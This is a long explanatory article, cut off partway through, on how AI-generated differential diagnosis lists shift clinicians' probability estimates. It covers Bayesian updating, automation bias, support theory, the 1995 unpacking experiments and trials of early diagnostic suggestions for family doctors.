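# How AI-generated differential diagnosis lists change clinicians' probability judgments

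## Differential diagnosis, probability and what an AI list should change

A differential diagnosis is the set of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, often ranked from most to least likely. Clinicians draw up these lists from memory, reference books and conversations with colleagues, and software now writes them too. In the United States, 81% of physicians used AI in their practice in 2026, up from 38% in 2023, according to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026). Only 17% used it for assistive diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024, according to the survey report (American Medical Association, 2026).

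A diagnosis list written by someone or something else can help a clinician by naming a condition they had not considered. It can also distort their judgment if they give too much weight to the conditions it includes and too little to those it omits. Telling help from distortion requires some idea of how much the list should change the clinician's probability estimates, which depends on how probability works in diagnosis.

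*Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, describes a cycle in which the clinician gathers information, forms hypotheses and revises the probability of each as more information arrives. The working diagnosis may be a single condition or a list of several, called a differential. As the list narrows to one or two candidates, the clinician checks whether the leading one accounts for the findings. Treatment can start before the diagnosis is certain, once the clinician has reduced the uncertainty enough to choose well.

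### From pre-test to post-test probability

The pre-test probability of a disease is the estimate before a new piece of information, and the post-test probability is the estimate after it. The information can be a laboratory result or a clinical finding such as a rash, a cough or the absence of fever. Its effect on the estimate depends on how often the finding occurs in people who have the disease (its sensitivity) and how often it is absent in people who do not (its specificity).

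Bayes' theorem combines these figures. The arithmetic is easiest in odds, meaning the probability divided by one minus the probability:

post-test odds = pre-test odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often a result occurs in people with the disease divided by how often it occurs in people without it. A ratio above one raises the probability of disease, a ratio below one lowers it, and a ratio of one leaves it unchanged.

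If a disease affects one person in 1,000 and a test for it has a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 95%, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 100/5, or 20. It raises the odds of disease from 1:999 to 20:999, which is a probability of about 2%. Counting people gives the same answer. Among 1,000 people, the one with the disease tests positive and so do about 50 without it, so about 1 in 51 people who test positive has the disease.

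### When a change in probability changes the action

A shift in probability matters to the patient when it leads the clinician to do something different. Pauker and Kassirer's standard account, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), derives two cut-offs. The clinician should neither test nor treat below the testing threshold, and should treat without further tests above the test-treatment threshold. Testing makes sense only between the two, where the result can determine whether to treat.

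Suppose no test is available, and treatment brings a benefit B to a patient who has the disease and a harm H to one who does not. If the disease has probability p, treatment is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p exceeds H/(H + B). If the benefit is nine times the harm, the threshold is 10%. This is why a clinician may treat suspected malaria when it is not very probable but will want near certainty before starting chemotherapy, a contrast drawn in *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*.

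Researchers can estimate doctors' real thresholds from their decisions. De Alencastro, Locatelli and colleagues (2020), in *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease*, sent written cases of sore throat and abdominal pain to general practitioners, mostly in Switzerland and the United States. Validated clinical scores gave the probability of streptococcal infection or appendicitis in each case. Half of the doctors would no longer rule out streptococcal infection at a true probability of 16%, and half would treat it at 88%, although the 88% figure is extrapolated beyond most of the cases they saw. For appendicitis, the thresholds were 52% and 69%.

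Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, point out that the scheme often does not fit conditions whose definition includes a health outcome, and that its original version left out the decision-maker's values. Witteman, Renooij and Koele (2007), in *Medicine in words and numbers*, stress that comparing a physician's estimate with the threshold is valid only if the estimate behaves like a true probability. They doubt that it does, partly because people give different estimates for different descriptions of the same event, as support theory claims.

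### Clinicians' estimates without AI

In *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024) asked 414 family physicians in Istanbul to estimate the probability of disease in six scenarios, before a test and after a positive or negative result. Median estimates were too high in every scenario. For breast cancer in a woman without symptoms, the median pre-test estimate was 10%, compared with about 0.2% according to the evidence. After a positive mammogram, the median rose to 50%, while the evidence supported 8.7% at most. Most of the benchmark figures came from international rather than Turkish data, which could explain a modest gap but is unlikely to explain the fiftyfold gap in the pre-test estimate for breast cancer.

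Morgan, Pineles and colleagues (2021) found the same tendency in an earlier survey of 553 US practitioners, *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing*, and examined its source. The respondents' median answer to the one-in-1,000 problem above was 95%, while the correct answer is 2%. The Istanbul physicians gave the same median answer to a similar question. For the clinical scenarios, Morgan and colleagues divided each respondent's post-test odds by their pre-test odds to find the likelihood ratio that person must have applied, knowingly or not.

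Some of these imputed ratios were accurate. For a positive urine culture, the median was 9.0, the same as the value in the literature. Most of the overestimation came from starting estimates that were too high. For pneumonia, respondents began at 80%, while the evidence supported 25–42%. But for a negative mammogram, the median imputed ratio was 1.0, which means the typical respondent did not lower the estimate at all. The correct ratio was between 0.05 and 0.24. A condition's absence from an AI list is also a kind of negative result, so clinicians might react too little to a list as well as too much.

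Doctors sometimes underestimate probabilities too. In the Swiss and American cases, De Alencastro and colleagues found that doctors put the probability of appendicitis too low 61% of the time, yet their decisions agreed fairly well with recommendations. An AI list could likewise distort a clinician's probabilities without changing the decision, and a trial that records only decisions would miss the distortion.

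### The kinds of list in use

The older kind of program is a symptom-based generator. DXplain, which a laboratory at Massachusetts General Hospital developed in the 1980s, holds more than 2,680 disease profiles and more than 6,100 clinical findings. The user enters findings from a fixed vocabulary, and the program compares them with the profiles and returns a ranked list of diagnoses. Clicking on a diagnosis shows the findings that support it.

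A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, takes the case and returns its answer as ordinary text. The user can ask for a ranking, an explanation or a certain number of diagnoses, and the same question may produce a different list the next time. If the user doesn't specify a number, list length varies by model. In *DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4 are comparable in a complex diagnostic challenge*, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 11.9 diagnoses per case and GPT-4 averaged 9.0, and the longer lists contained the final diagnosis less often.

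Lists of either kind may be ranked or unranked, with or without a number beside each diagnosis. A rank carries less information than a probability. The first condition might have a probability of 80%, or of 15% with several others almost as likely. Fluent wording does not make up for a missing number. *Conditional Perplexity Scoring for Large Language Model−Generated Differential Diagnoses in Case Reports*, published in September 2026, warns that a model's output can look convincing when the details of the case do not support it, and calls for ways to measure how strongly they do.

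Few lists explain why a condition was left out, and the reasons can be mundane. Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues (2025), in *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model*, tested DXplain and two language models from early 2024 on 36 difficult cases. All 36 correct diagnoses were in DXplain's knowledge base, yet it left some of them out of its top 25 even when every finding was entered. In a few cases, the findings were so nonspecific that the program ranked common diseases above the rare one the patient had. In another, the program's profile of the disease lacked a relevant laboratory finding. A patient with aortic dissection, a tear in the body's main artery, had had chest pain for three weeks, and the program counted that long duration too heavily against the diagnosis. A clinician who read the omission as a considered judgment against dissection would have been badly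 misled about a disease for which the threshold for testing should be very low.

### Automation bias, anchoring and reasonable updating

Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its reliability warrants. The usual definition in the research literature speaks of automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", in the wording that Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, adopt. It produces two sorts of mistake. In a commission error, the person follows wrong advice, for instance by adopting a wrong diagnosis because the AI suggested it. In an omission error, the person misses something because the system did not flag it. (Some diagnostic trials use "omission error" for the rejection of a correct suggestion, which is nearly the opposite failing.)

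Lyell and colleagues measured both omission and commission errors in 120 senior medical students, who prescribed drugs in nine simulated cases. Each case contained one dangerous order. Sometimes the software flagged it, sometimes the software missed it and raised a false alarm about a safe drug, and sometimes there were no alerts. Students missed the dangerous order in 78% of cases when the software failed to flag it and in 49% of cases without alerts, so the faulty software added 29 percentage points to the miss rate. The difference was larger for commission errors, with students withholding the safe drug in 64% of cases after a false alarm and in 7% without alerts.

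It is harder to say how much of this was unreasonable. The researchers had told the students that the alerts were "highly accurate, but occasionally have been incorrect", and a student who believed this had some reason to relax when no alert appeared. But the students also had a drug reference on screen and instructions to check it every time, and their clearest failing was to skip this easy check. The experiment recorded prescribing errors, not probabilities, so it cannot show how far the students' beliefs moved.

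Anchoring is a different tendency: adjusting too little from the first value or hypothesis one meets, whatever its source. Phang, Ravani and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Medicine residents use heuristics to estimate disease probability*, tested it on 55 doctors in specialist training in Calgary. Before reading about a possible case of hyperthyroidism, an overactive thyroid, some rated their agreement with the claim that more than 95% of young women with marked weight loss have the condition. Others rated the claim that fewer than one in 100 million do. Both claims are absurd, and neither should have affected the estimate. Over this case and a similar one, the anchor favoring the target diagnosis roughly doubled its odds (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 3.81). Doubling the odds would raise an estimate of 30% to about 46%. The doctors had only 90 seconds per case and no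 references, which favors shortcuts, but the study recorded stated probabilities, which few later studies of AI advice collect.

An AI list can lead to anchoring or automation bias. A clinician who fixes on the first diagnosis because it came first is anchoring, and would presumably do the same with a colleague's note. A clinician who stops considering other diagnoses because a computer has already produced a list is showing automation bias.

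A clinician can also have a good reason to change an estimate after seeing a list, because the list is evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a pattern of "calibrated reliance", in which the clinician forms hypotheses first, treats the system's output as one item of evidence and looks into any disagreement. This pattern is an ideal type, not an observed group of doctors. In the stricter sense, calibration means that stated probabilities match how often the disease is present: of all the patients to whom a well-calibrated clinician gives a 30% chance of some disease, about 30% have it. To stay calibrated after seeing an AI list, the clinician has to change the estimate by the right amount, which Bayes' theorem can give.

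### How far an omission should move the estimate

Suppose a clinician has taken a history, examined the patient and given diagnosis U a probability of 30%. An AI system then reviews the case and returns a list without U. How much the clinician should change that probability depends on how often the system omits U when patients have it and how often it omits U when they do not.

Suppose the system omits U in 80% of cases where U is false and in 10% of cases where U is true. The second figure measures failures of coverage, where coverage is the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis appears anywhere on the list. The likelihood ratio of an omission is then 0.10/0.80, or 0.125. The clinician's pre-test odds are 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. Multiplying the two gives post-test odds of 0.054, a probability of about 5%.

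Now let the system omit U in half of the cases where U is true. The likelihood ratio becomes 0.50/0.80, or 0.625, the odds come to 0.268, and the probability is about 21%. The same result in head counts, for 1,000 patients like this one:

| | System omits U in 10% of true cases | System omits U in 50% of true cases |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with U whose list omits it | 30 of 300 | 150 of 300 |
| Patients without U whose list omits it | 560 of 700 | 560 of 700 |
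| Probability of U when the list omits it | 30/590, about 5% | 150/710, about 21% |
| Probability of U when the list names it | 270/410, about 66% | 150/290, about 52% |

The two answers can lead to different care. If U were streptococcal sore throat and the clinician used the 16% testing threshold that De Alencastro and colleagues estimated, the clinician would test at a probability of 30% and still test at 21%, but not at 5%. With their appendicitis threshold of 52%, all three probabilities are below the threshold, so the list should not change the decision.

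The clinician on the ward will rarely know either rate, and an average can mislead because the figures in the example have to hold for patients who resemble this one. DXplain's omissions clustered in cases with vague findings or an unusual presentation, so for such a patient a missing diagnosis is weaker evidence against that diagnosis than the program's overall coverage would suggest. Evaluations also tend to provide data on only one of the two rates. Feldman and colleagues recorded whether the correct diagnosis appeared and how high it ranked, which helps estimate the 10% or the 50%, but they did not record how often a list leaves out a plausible condition that the patient turns out not to have.

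Still, the example shows what should count as bias, which is changing a probability estimate by more than the list's coverage justifies. A fall from 30% to 5% is correct for the first system and much too large for the second. A clinician who drops to 5% with the second system has applied a likelihood ratio of about 0.12 instead of 0.625, as if the system missed U one time in ten when it misses U half the time. Showing bias therefore requires the clinician's estimates before and after seeing the list and the system's omission rates, not just evidence that the estimate changed. A wrong final answer doesn't show bias either, because about one in twenty patients correctly estimated at 5% will have U.

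## Physicians given short and long lists: the 1995 experiments

An early experiment on incomplete lists of causes was about cars that would not start. In *Fault Trees* (1978, reprinted in 2012), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein gave people a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to sort a system's possible failures into branches. The full tree had seven branches: a weak battery, a faulty starting system, a faulty ignition system, a faulty fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 cases of a car failing to start and divided them among the branches. Other participants did the same using a tree with three branches removed.

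Removing a branch from the diagram does not make its faults any rarer, so those cases belong under "all other problems". Suppose people who see the full tree put 40 of the 100 cases under three branches and five under "all other problems". People who see the tree without those three branches should then put 45 under "all other problems". Participants, including experienced mechanics, fell well short of this and assigned missing cases to the branches they could still see. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, a later comparison of experts and laypeople, calls this the pruning bias and found that people who knew more about the subject were less prone to it but still did not adjust fully.

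### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers an explanation. In standard probability theory, an event has the same probability however it is described. In support theory, people attach probabilities to hypotheses, which are descriptions of events. People tend to judge "death due to traffic accident, drowning, electrocution, or any other accident" more probable than "death due to an accident", though both cover the same deaths. Replacing the general phrase with named possibilities is called unpacking.

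Each hypothesis has some amount of support, written s, which stands for the strength of the evidence as the person sees it. When either A or B must be true, the judged probability of A is

P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

With six units of support for A and four for B, A gets 60% and B gets 40%. The formula keeps the two totaling 100%, as ordinary probability requires. The departure from ordinary probability comes from a rule about support itself, which Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, write as follows for a hypothesis H with two parts:

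s(H) ≤ s(H₁ or H₂) ≤ s(H₁) + s(H₂)

A general description has no more support than one that names its parts, and the description that names them has no more than the parts' total support when people judge them separately. Naming a possibility may remind people of something they would otherwise have forgotten. It may also draw their attention to the possibility, giving it more weight even if they already had it in mind.

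In diagnosis, the alternatives to a favored condition are often grouped together as "something else". Koehler and colleagues use a discounting factor, w, between 0 and 1, to describe how much support the alternatives lose when they are grouped this way. If the other possibilities are B, C and D, the support for "not A" is w × (s(B) + s(C) + s(D)). If A has four units of support and the alternatives have four between them, someone who weighed every alternative in full would give A 50%. With w at 0.5, the alternatives count for only two units, and A gets 4/6, or 67%.

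They also propose that w shrinks as the support for A grows, since a person with a strong favorite has less reason to think through the alternatives. In one of their tests, 115 students and staff at Stanford judged how likely a student was to have majored in each of economics, political science, psychology and sociology, given one course the student had taken. Participants knew that one of the four had to be right, so each person's answers should have totaled 100%. The totals were higher for all but seven people. The excess was larger when the course suited all four majors (such as statistics) than when it suited none of them (such as modern physics). A clinical equivalent would be fever and fatigue, which fit dozens of diseases, so each disease considered alone would seem more probable than it should.

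### Two named diagnoses or five

In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) tested the theory in four experiments with physicians and medical students. None involved AI. The researchers wrote the lists themselves and assigned the versions at random. Within each experiment, every version contained the same facts about the patient, so any difference between groups came from the wording.

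In the first experiment, 59 house officers (doctors in hospital training) at Stanford received the case of a 22-year-old actress. She had had pain in her lower right abdomen for 12 hours, and her last period was four weeks earlier. Half of the doctors estimated probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy (a pregnancy outside the womb) and "none of the above". The other half had a longer list that also included appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. The researchers told all the doctors that the patient had only one condition, so each doctor's probabilities had to total 100%.

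| Average probability | Short list | Long list |
|---|---|---|
| Gastroenteritis | 31% | 16% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | about 19% | about 15% |
| Everything else | 50% | 69% |

The figures for ectopic pregnancy follow from the other figures, because the answers had to total 100%. On the long list, "everything else" is the sum of the probabilities for the three added diagnoses and "none of the above". It covers the same diseases as "none of the above" on the short list, so the two figures in the bottom row should match. But naming three of those diseases raised the figure by 19 percentage points, and the probability of gastroenteritis fell by about half. Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.005).

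The averages also give a rough value for the discounting factor. On the short list, the two named diagnoses together and all other diseases each had 50% of the support. On the long list, which named three of those other diseases, the ratio of the others to the original two was 69 to 31, or about 2.2 to 1. Relative to the original two, the other diseases therefore had about 45% as much support on the short list as on the long one.

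This estimate assumes that support for gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy stayed the same, which may not be true. If it were, both probabilities would have fallen in proportion, to about 19% and 12%. Gastroenteritis fell further than that, and ectopic pregnancy fell less. With about 30 doctors in each group, this could be chance, or the added diagnoses may have competed more directly with gastroenteritis.

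Redelmeier and colleagues attribute the result to memory, attention or both. Memory cannot easily explain all of it, because pain in the lower right of the abdomen is the classic sign of appendicitis, and it is hard to believe that many hospital doctors didn't think of the diagnosis. More plausibly, they thought of it but gave it too little weight when estimating the probability of "none of the above".

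The experiment shows that the doctors' probabilities depended on the length of the list, which should not have mattered. It cannot show which group was more accurate, because the patient was fictional and had no true diagnosis. It also compared a short list with a long one, rather than a list with no list, so it is only indirect evidence about clinicians who work alone and then open an AI tool.

### Four outcomes, then two

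The next experiment was about prognosis, where the possible outcomes are obvious. At Tel Aviv University, 52 expert physicians read about a 67-year-old retired farmer in hospital with an uncomplicated heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes. The average estimates were 14% for dying during the admission, 26% for surviving the admission but dying within a year, 55% for living between one and ten years, and 69% for living more than ten years.

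The farmer must have exactly one of these outcomes, so the four averages should total 100%. They totaled 164%, with a 95% confidence interval of 134% to 194%. Each group also judged its own outcome more likely than its frequency in the medical literature would suggest.

Forgetting cannot explain this, because a physician judging the chance of surviving ten years does not need a reminder that the patient might die sooner. Redelmeier and colleagues therefore attribute it to attention, with each question directing physicians to one period and away from the rest. A single discounting factor of about 0.41, close to the 0.45 from the abdominal-pain case, would reproduce all four averages. The similarity may be chance, since there were only about 13 physicians per outcome. In both cases, though, physicians seem to have given possibilities less than half their full weight when the question did not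 name them.

The researchers tested a simpler explanation, that people inflate the probability of whatever they are asked to judge. They gave the same heart-attack case to 149 fourth-year medical students in Toronto. Half estimated the chance that the patient would survive the hospital stay, and half the chance that he would die during it. If the explanation were right, the two average estimates would total more than 100%. They were 78% for survival and 21% for death, a total of 99% (95% confidence interval 94% to 104%).

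This matches support theory, because neither outcome includes unnamed alternatives. The comparison would have been cleaner with the same kind of participant in both versions, but the control used students and the 164% came from experts.

### A change in the decision to scan

The last experiment measured a decision rather than probabilities. Another 148 fourth-year students in Toronto read about a 43-year-old journalist with two days of fever and headache. She had lupus, an autoimmune disease, and treated it with steroids, which can weaken the defenses against infection. She did not look sick or have a stiff neck, but the area over her frontal sinuses was tender.

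For half of the students, the case ended with a remark that many diagnoses were possible, "including sinusitis". For the others, the remark also mentioned inflammation of the blood vessels in the brain, lupus affecting the brain, an opportunistic infection inside the skull, and a subdural hematoma (bleeding between the brain and the skull). Sinusitis does not normally require a CT scan of the head, but the other conditions are more serious and could justify one. A scan was recommended by 20% of the students who saw only sinusitis and 32% of those who saw the longer list.

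This experiment is the only one of the four in which the wording changed what happened to the patient, but it has the weakest statistical support. The paper reports a p-value below 0.05. Comparing 20% with 32% in two groups of 74 gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.09, so the published figure probably reflects a one-sided test. The effect is in the direction support theory predicts, but a larger sample is needed to establish an effect of this size.

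The experiment also doesn't show whether the additional scans were a good idea. If a patient on long-term steroids has a fever and headache, a student who reads about infections inside the skull and then orders a scan may be correcting an oversight. But a longer list could also lead to needless scans if it named serious conditions that hardly fit the patient.

### Whether a name on the list is a hint

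A doctor who sees ectopic pregnancy on a questionnaire might reasonably suppose that the researchers had a reason to put it there. The doctors in the experiments may therefore have been treating the researchers' choice of words as information, as people do in ordinary conversation, rather than discounting unnamed possibilities.

Redelmeier and colleagues raise this objection and accept that it may explain part of the effect, but they doubt that it explains all of it. If being asked about an outcome were a hint that it was likely, the probabilities in the two-outcome control should have totaled more than 100% as well. The experts in Tel Aviv knew that other physicians were judging other outcomes, which should have weakened any hint. In earlier non-medical studies, unpacking still raised probabilities when participants knew that chance had determined which hypothesis they would judge.

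These replies are convincing for the heart-attack case but less so for the CT case. The students in the CT case had no reason to think the list was arbitrary, and a remark that mentions bleeding inside the skull sounds like advice from someone who takes the possibility seriously. The experiment had no version that could separate the effect of a hint from the effect of a change in attention. The abdominal-pain case had no such version either, although a hint is less likely to have mattered there because the doctors hardly needed one to consider appendicitis.

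The lists in the 1995 experiments were assigned at random, so they should not have changed the physicians' probability estimates. An AI list carries information about the patient because the software generates it from the patient's findings, so the clinician's estimate should change somewhat. Experiments with real AI output therefore can't use zero change as the correct baseline.

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) studied a similar problem with the car diagrams. Their experiment was designed to distinguish three explanations for why people give too little probability to "all other problems." The availability explanation is that people don't think of causes missing from the diagram. The ambiguity explanation is that people are unsure what the remaining branches include, so they may file a missing cause under one of those. The credibility explanation is that people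 assume whoever drew the diagram included everything important. Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the story behind the diagram was, and separately recorded which causes people could produce.

Availability, ambiguity and credibility could all play a role when a clinician reads an AI list. Availability would apply to a rare disease that the clinician has not encountered since medical school. Ambiguity would apply when the list includes "viral infection" and the clinician counts an unlisted virus as part of it. Credibility is the trickiest to assess, because a clinician may be right to trust that a list is complete if its coverage is high.

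None of the three explanations fits the heart-attack experiment well. Its outcomes were easy to bring to mind, had exact boundaries and were not presented as a complete list, yet the total still came to 164%. Physicians therefore seem to discount unnamed possibilities even without a forgotten disease, a vague category or misplaced trust, though any of these could add to the effect.

### When naming examples lowers a probability

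Under support theory, unpacking a hypothesis can raise its support or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. In *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) found that unpacking can lower support. They gave 162 first-year students in Britain and the United States short descriptions, including one of Sarah, a cheerful eight-year-old who loves her stuffed animals. Some students judged how likely it was that Sarah hated some types of pets, while others judged how likely it was that she hated "tarantulas or some other types of pets", or "horses or some other types of pets". All three versions cover the same possibilities.

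Across all the descriptions, the average probability was 56.2% with no example and 57.3% with a typical one, such as tarantulas. It fell to 44.6% with an atypical example, such as horses. Psychologists call it superadditivity when the whole gets a higher probability than its spelled-out version.

Two further groups spent one minute studying a list of words that included the examples, then judged the version with no example. Their averages stayed at about 55%, whether the examples were typical or not. Having horses in mind did not lower the estimate, which fell only when the question itself mentioned horses.

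Hadjichristidis and colleagues suggest that people understand a broad category through its typical members. A typical example then adds nothing, because people were already thinking of it, while an atypical one introduces a member with little support. People may also average the support for the examples instead of adding it up, so that a weak example lowers the result. Their experiment had only seven usable descriptions, and the results were weaker in tests of whether the pattern would generalize to others.

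But Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, also found that typical examples had no effect and atypical ones lowered probability judgments. When asked about causes of death, people gave "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" a lower probability than "a disease". Redden and Frederick (2011), in *Unpacking Unpacking*, add a different reason for such drops: a longer description is harder to take in, and people treat the difficulty as a sign that the event is improbable. Their six studies found that extra detail can make an event seem less likely, especially when the details were already easy to think of.

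The pets experiment casts only limited doubt on the 1995 findings, because the two lines of research asked for different kinds of judgment. The students in the pets experiment gave one number for a whole description, while the house officers gave a number for each diagnosis, which the researchers then added up. A far-fetched diagnosis listed separately gets a small number, perhaps 1%, which cannot lower the total. A clinician who looks over an AI list and forms a single impression of how likely it is to contain the answer is closer to the students, so a few far-fetched entries might make the whole list seem less believable.

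Separate probability judgments for two opposite answers can also total less than 100% on average, as in experiments by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz that Hadjichristidis and colleagues cite. In one, some people judged the probability that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others judged the reverse. Most people know little about either, and each answer on its own seemed poorly supported. Other two-way questions may therefore not produce a total as close to 100% as the 99% in the two-outcome control, especially when the clinician has little evidence for either answer.

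The variety of the examples can also affect probability judgments. In four experiments with 1,115 participants, Hadjichristidis, Geipel and Gopalakrishna Pillai, in *Diversity Effects in Subjective Probability Judgment*, compared descriptions that gave similar examples with descriptions that gave varied ones. Some participants judged the chance of a vacation in "Switzerland, Germany, Austria, or some other European country", while others saw Portugal and Ireland in place of Switzerland and Germany. Overall, participants gave higher probabilities when the examples were varied, possibly because varied examples bring more of the category to mind. If that holds in medicine, a list of five conditions from different organs would remind a clinician of more of the other possible causes of pain than a list of five abdominal infections.

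### Two predictions for an AI list

If support theory is right, a clinician who already favors a diagnosis will change two probability judgments after seeing an AI list. The clinician will give the favored diagnosis a lower probability, because the list names its rivals. The clinician will also give the listed diagnoses a higher total probability, leaving a smaller residual, which is the probability of everything not on the list.

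Both can happen at once. Suppose the clinician's favored diagnosis has four units of support. The AI list names it and three rivals, which together have four units when named. The list omits two more diagnoses, which together would have two units if named. Suppose also that any diagnosis the clinician lumps under "something else" keeps half its support, a little more than the 1995 averages imply.

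| Judged probability | No list | With the AI list | Every diagnosis named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favored diagnosis | 57% | 44% | 40% |
| Its three listed rivals | 29% | 44% | 40% |
| The two unlisted diagnoses | 14% | 11% | 20% |

Without a list, the clinician gives the favored diagnosis 4/7, or 57%, and leaves 43% for everything else, which the table divides in proportion to support. With the list, the three rivals count in full and the clinician is less overconfident about the favored diagnosis, which drops to 4/9, or 44%, close to the 40% it would get if every possibility were named. But the two unlisted diagnoses fall from a combined 14% to 11%, even further below the 20% they would get if they were named too.

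If the discounting factor shrinks as the favored diagnosis gets stronger, as Koehler and colleagues propose, the list should have its largest effect on the most confident clinicians. With the factor at 0.25 instead of 0.5, the favored diagnosis falls from 73% to 47%. To counter overconfidence, Redelmeier and colleagues recommend that clinicians break "something else" into specific conditions and compare possibilities described in equal detail. An AI list does part of this work for them, but only for the conditions it includes.

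The example doesn't count the AI's opinion as evidence. If the list puts the clinician's favored diagnosis first, that agreement may raise the diagnosis's support enough to cancel the fall. The best test of the first prediction would therefore give some clinicians a list with only the favored diagnosis and others a list that also includes its rivals, for the same patient and with both lists described as coming from the same system. Both groups would see the AI endorse the favored diagnosis, and support theory predicts that the group that also saw the rivals would give it a lower probability. Comparing each clinician's estimates before and after seeing a list, as in the study of family doctors in the next section, is closer to practice but mixes the effect of naming the rivals with the effect of the AI's advice.

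To test the second prediction, researchers need a probability for the residual. They could choose a set of plausible diagnoses, randomly vary which ones appear on the list, and compare the probabilities the same diagnoses receive when listed and when unlisted. They could not ask about an unlisted diagnosis by name, because naming it would unpack it. Clinicians would instead have to write down their own diagnoses and assign a probability to each, and then to "anything else".

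A smaller probability for unlisted diagnoses indicates bias only if it is, on average, below the rate at which the lists omit the correct diagnosis. If the correct diagnosis is missing from 20% of a system's lists, clinicians should assign unlisted diagnoses an average probability of about 20% over many such cases. An average of 8% would mean that they greatly overestimated how complete the lists were.

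The wording of the question could also affect the result. *Support Theory* reports that totals exceed 100% by a wider margin when people judge probabilities than when they judge frequencies, so asking "how many of 100 patients like this one" might show a smaller effect than asking for a percentage. The effect would probably not disappear, since the people who overlooked missing branches in the car diagrams were giving their answers as cases out of 100.

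## Family doctors shown suggestions after a first diagnosis

Clinicians often have a diagnosis in mind before they open a diagnostic tool. Support theory predicts that naming the alternatives to a diagnosis makes it seem less probable, so a list of suggestions should leave these clinicians less sure of their first diagnosis. Kourtidis, Nurek and colleagues (2022) tested this in three online experiments with family doctors in England, reported in *Influences of early diagnostic suggestions on clinical reasoning*. The researchers prepared the lists in advance instead of using a live AI system, and doctors rated their certainty from 0 to 10 instead of giving a probability.

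### Earlier trials of early suggestions

The experiments were designed to explain why lists had made doctors more accurate in three trials by the same research group. In the first trial, reported in *Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of GPs* (Kostopoulou, Rosen and colleagues, 2014), 297 family doctors diagnosed nine simulated patients online while a researcher answered their questions about each patient. The correct diagnosis was always less common than the main alternative. One patient, for example, had ovarian cancer, but irritable bowel syndrome could explain some of her symptoms.

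A third of the doctors worked unaided, a third read a list of possible diagnoses before asking any questions, and the rest gave a diagnosis first and then saw a list of the possibilities that their questions had not ruled out. The early lists, which the researchers adapted from DXplain, averaged 17 diagnoses and always included the correct one. Accuracy was 63% without a list, 69% with an early list (odds ratio 1.31, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66), and 65% with a late list, which was too close to the unaided figure to count as an improvement.

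*Early diagnostic suggestions improve accuracy of family physicians* (Kostopoulou, Lionis and colleagues, 2015) reports a repeat of the trial with 150 Greek doctors, in which the gain from early lists was larger (odds ratio 1.67, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 2.31). In both countries, doctors who saw the list late rarely changed their diagnosis.

Kostopoulou, Porat and colleagues (2017) then studied face-to-face consultations in *Diagnostic accuracy of GPs when using an early-intervention decision support system*. Using their usual records software, 34 London doctors each saw six actors playing patients. On a later day, they each saw six more, using a program that displayed 16 to 22 diagnoses as soon as they entered the patient's complaint. Diagnostic accuracy rose from 49.5% to 58.3% with the program.

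A system built on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, has since produced a similar result. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes 260 spoken consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients, some with an AI differential that updated as they talked. The doctor's final list of one to three diagnoses included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it. The doctor's first choice was correct in 57.0% with the AI and 47.8% without it, a difference that could be chance (p = 0.08). One of the three authors works for the company that makes the system.

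A list can raise accuracy by supplying a diagnosis the doctor would have missed. It could also make doctors doubt their first idea and look further. The notes doctors wrote in the actor trial give some support to this second explanation. Kostopoulou, Tracey and Delaney (2021) analyzed these notes in *Can decision support combat incompleteness and bias in routine primary care data?* and found that, on average, 71% of the recorded items related to the doctor's final diagnosis without the program and 63% with it. Doctors with a list may have explored more alternatives, but the program also made findings easier to record, which could produce the same difference. In the UK online trial, doctors with an early list did not ask more questions.

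Doctors in the actor trial were more certain of their working diagnosis with the program (8.01) than without it (7.61, p = 0.005). They gave this rating at the end of the consultation, about whatever diagnosis they had reached by then, so the result doesn't directly contradict the prediction. They were also right more often with the program, so some extra certainty was justified.

### Experiment 1: certainty before and after a list

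Kourtidis and colleagues instead asked doctors to rate their certainty in the same diagnosis twice. In their first experiment, 194 doctors read short descriptions of a patient with chest pain and a patient with breathlessness, named a diagnosis for each, and rated their certainty. For one of the two patients, they then had to spend at least ten seconds on an alphabetical list of 18 or 23 suggestions, which the instructions attributed to "a decision aid trialled at your practice". Finally, they received new findings that fitted the expected diagnosis but also others, and rated their certainty in their first diagnosis again.

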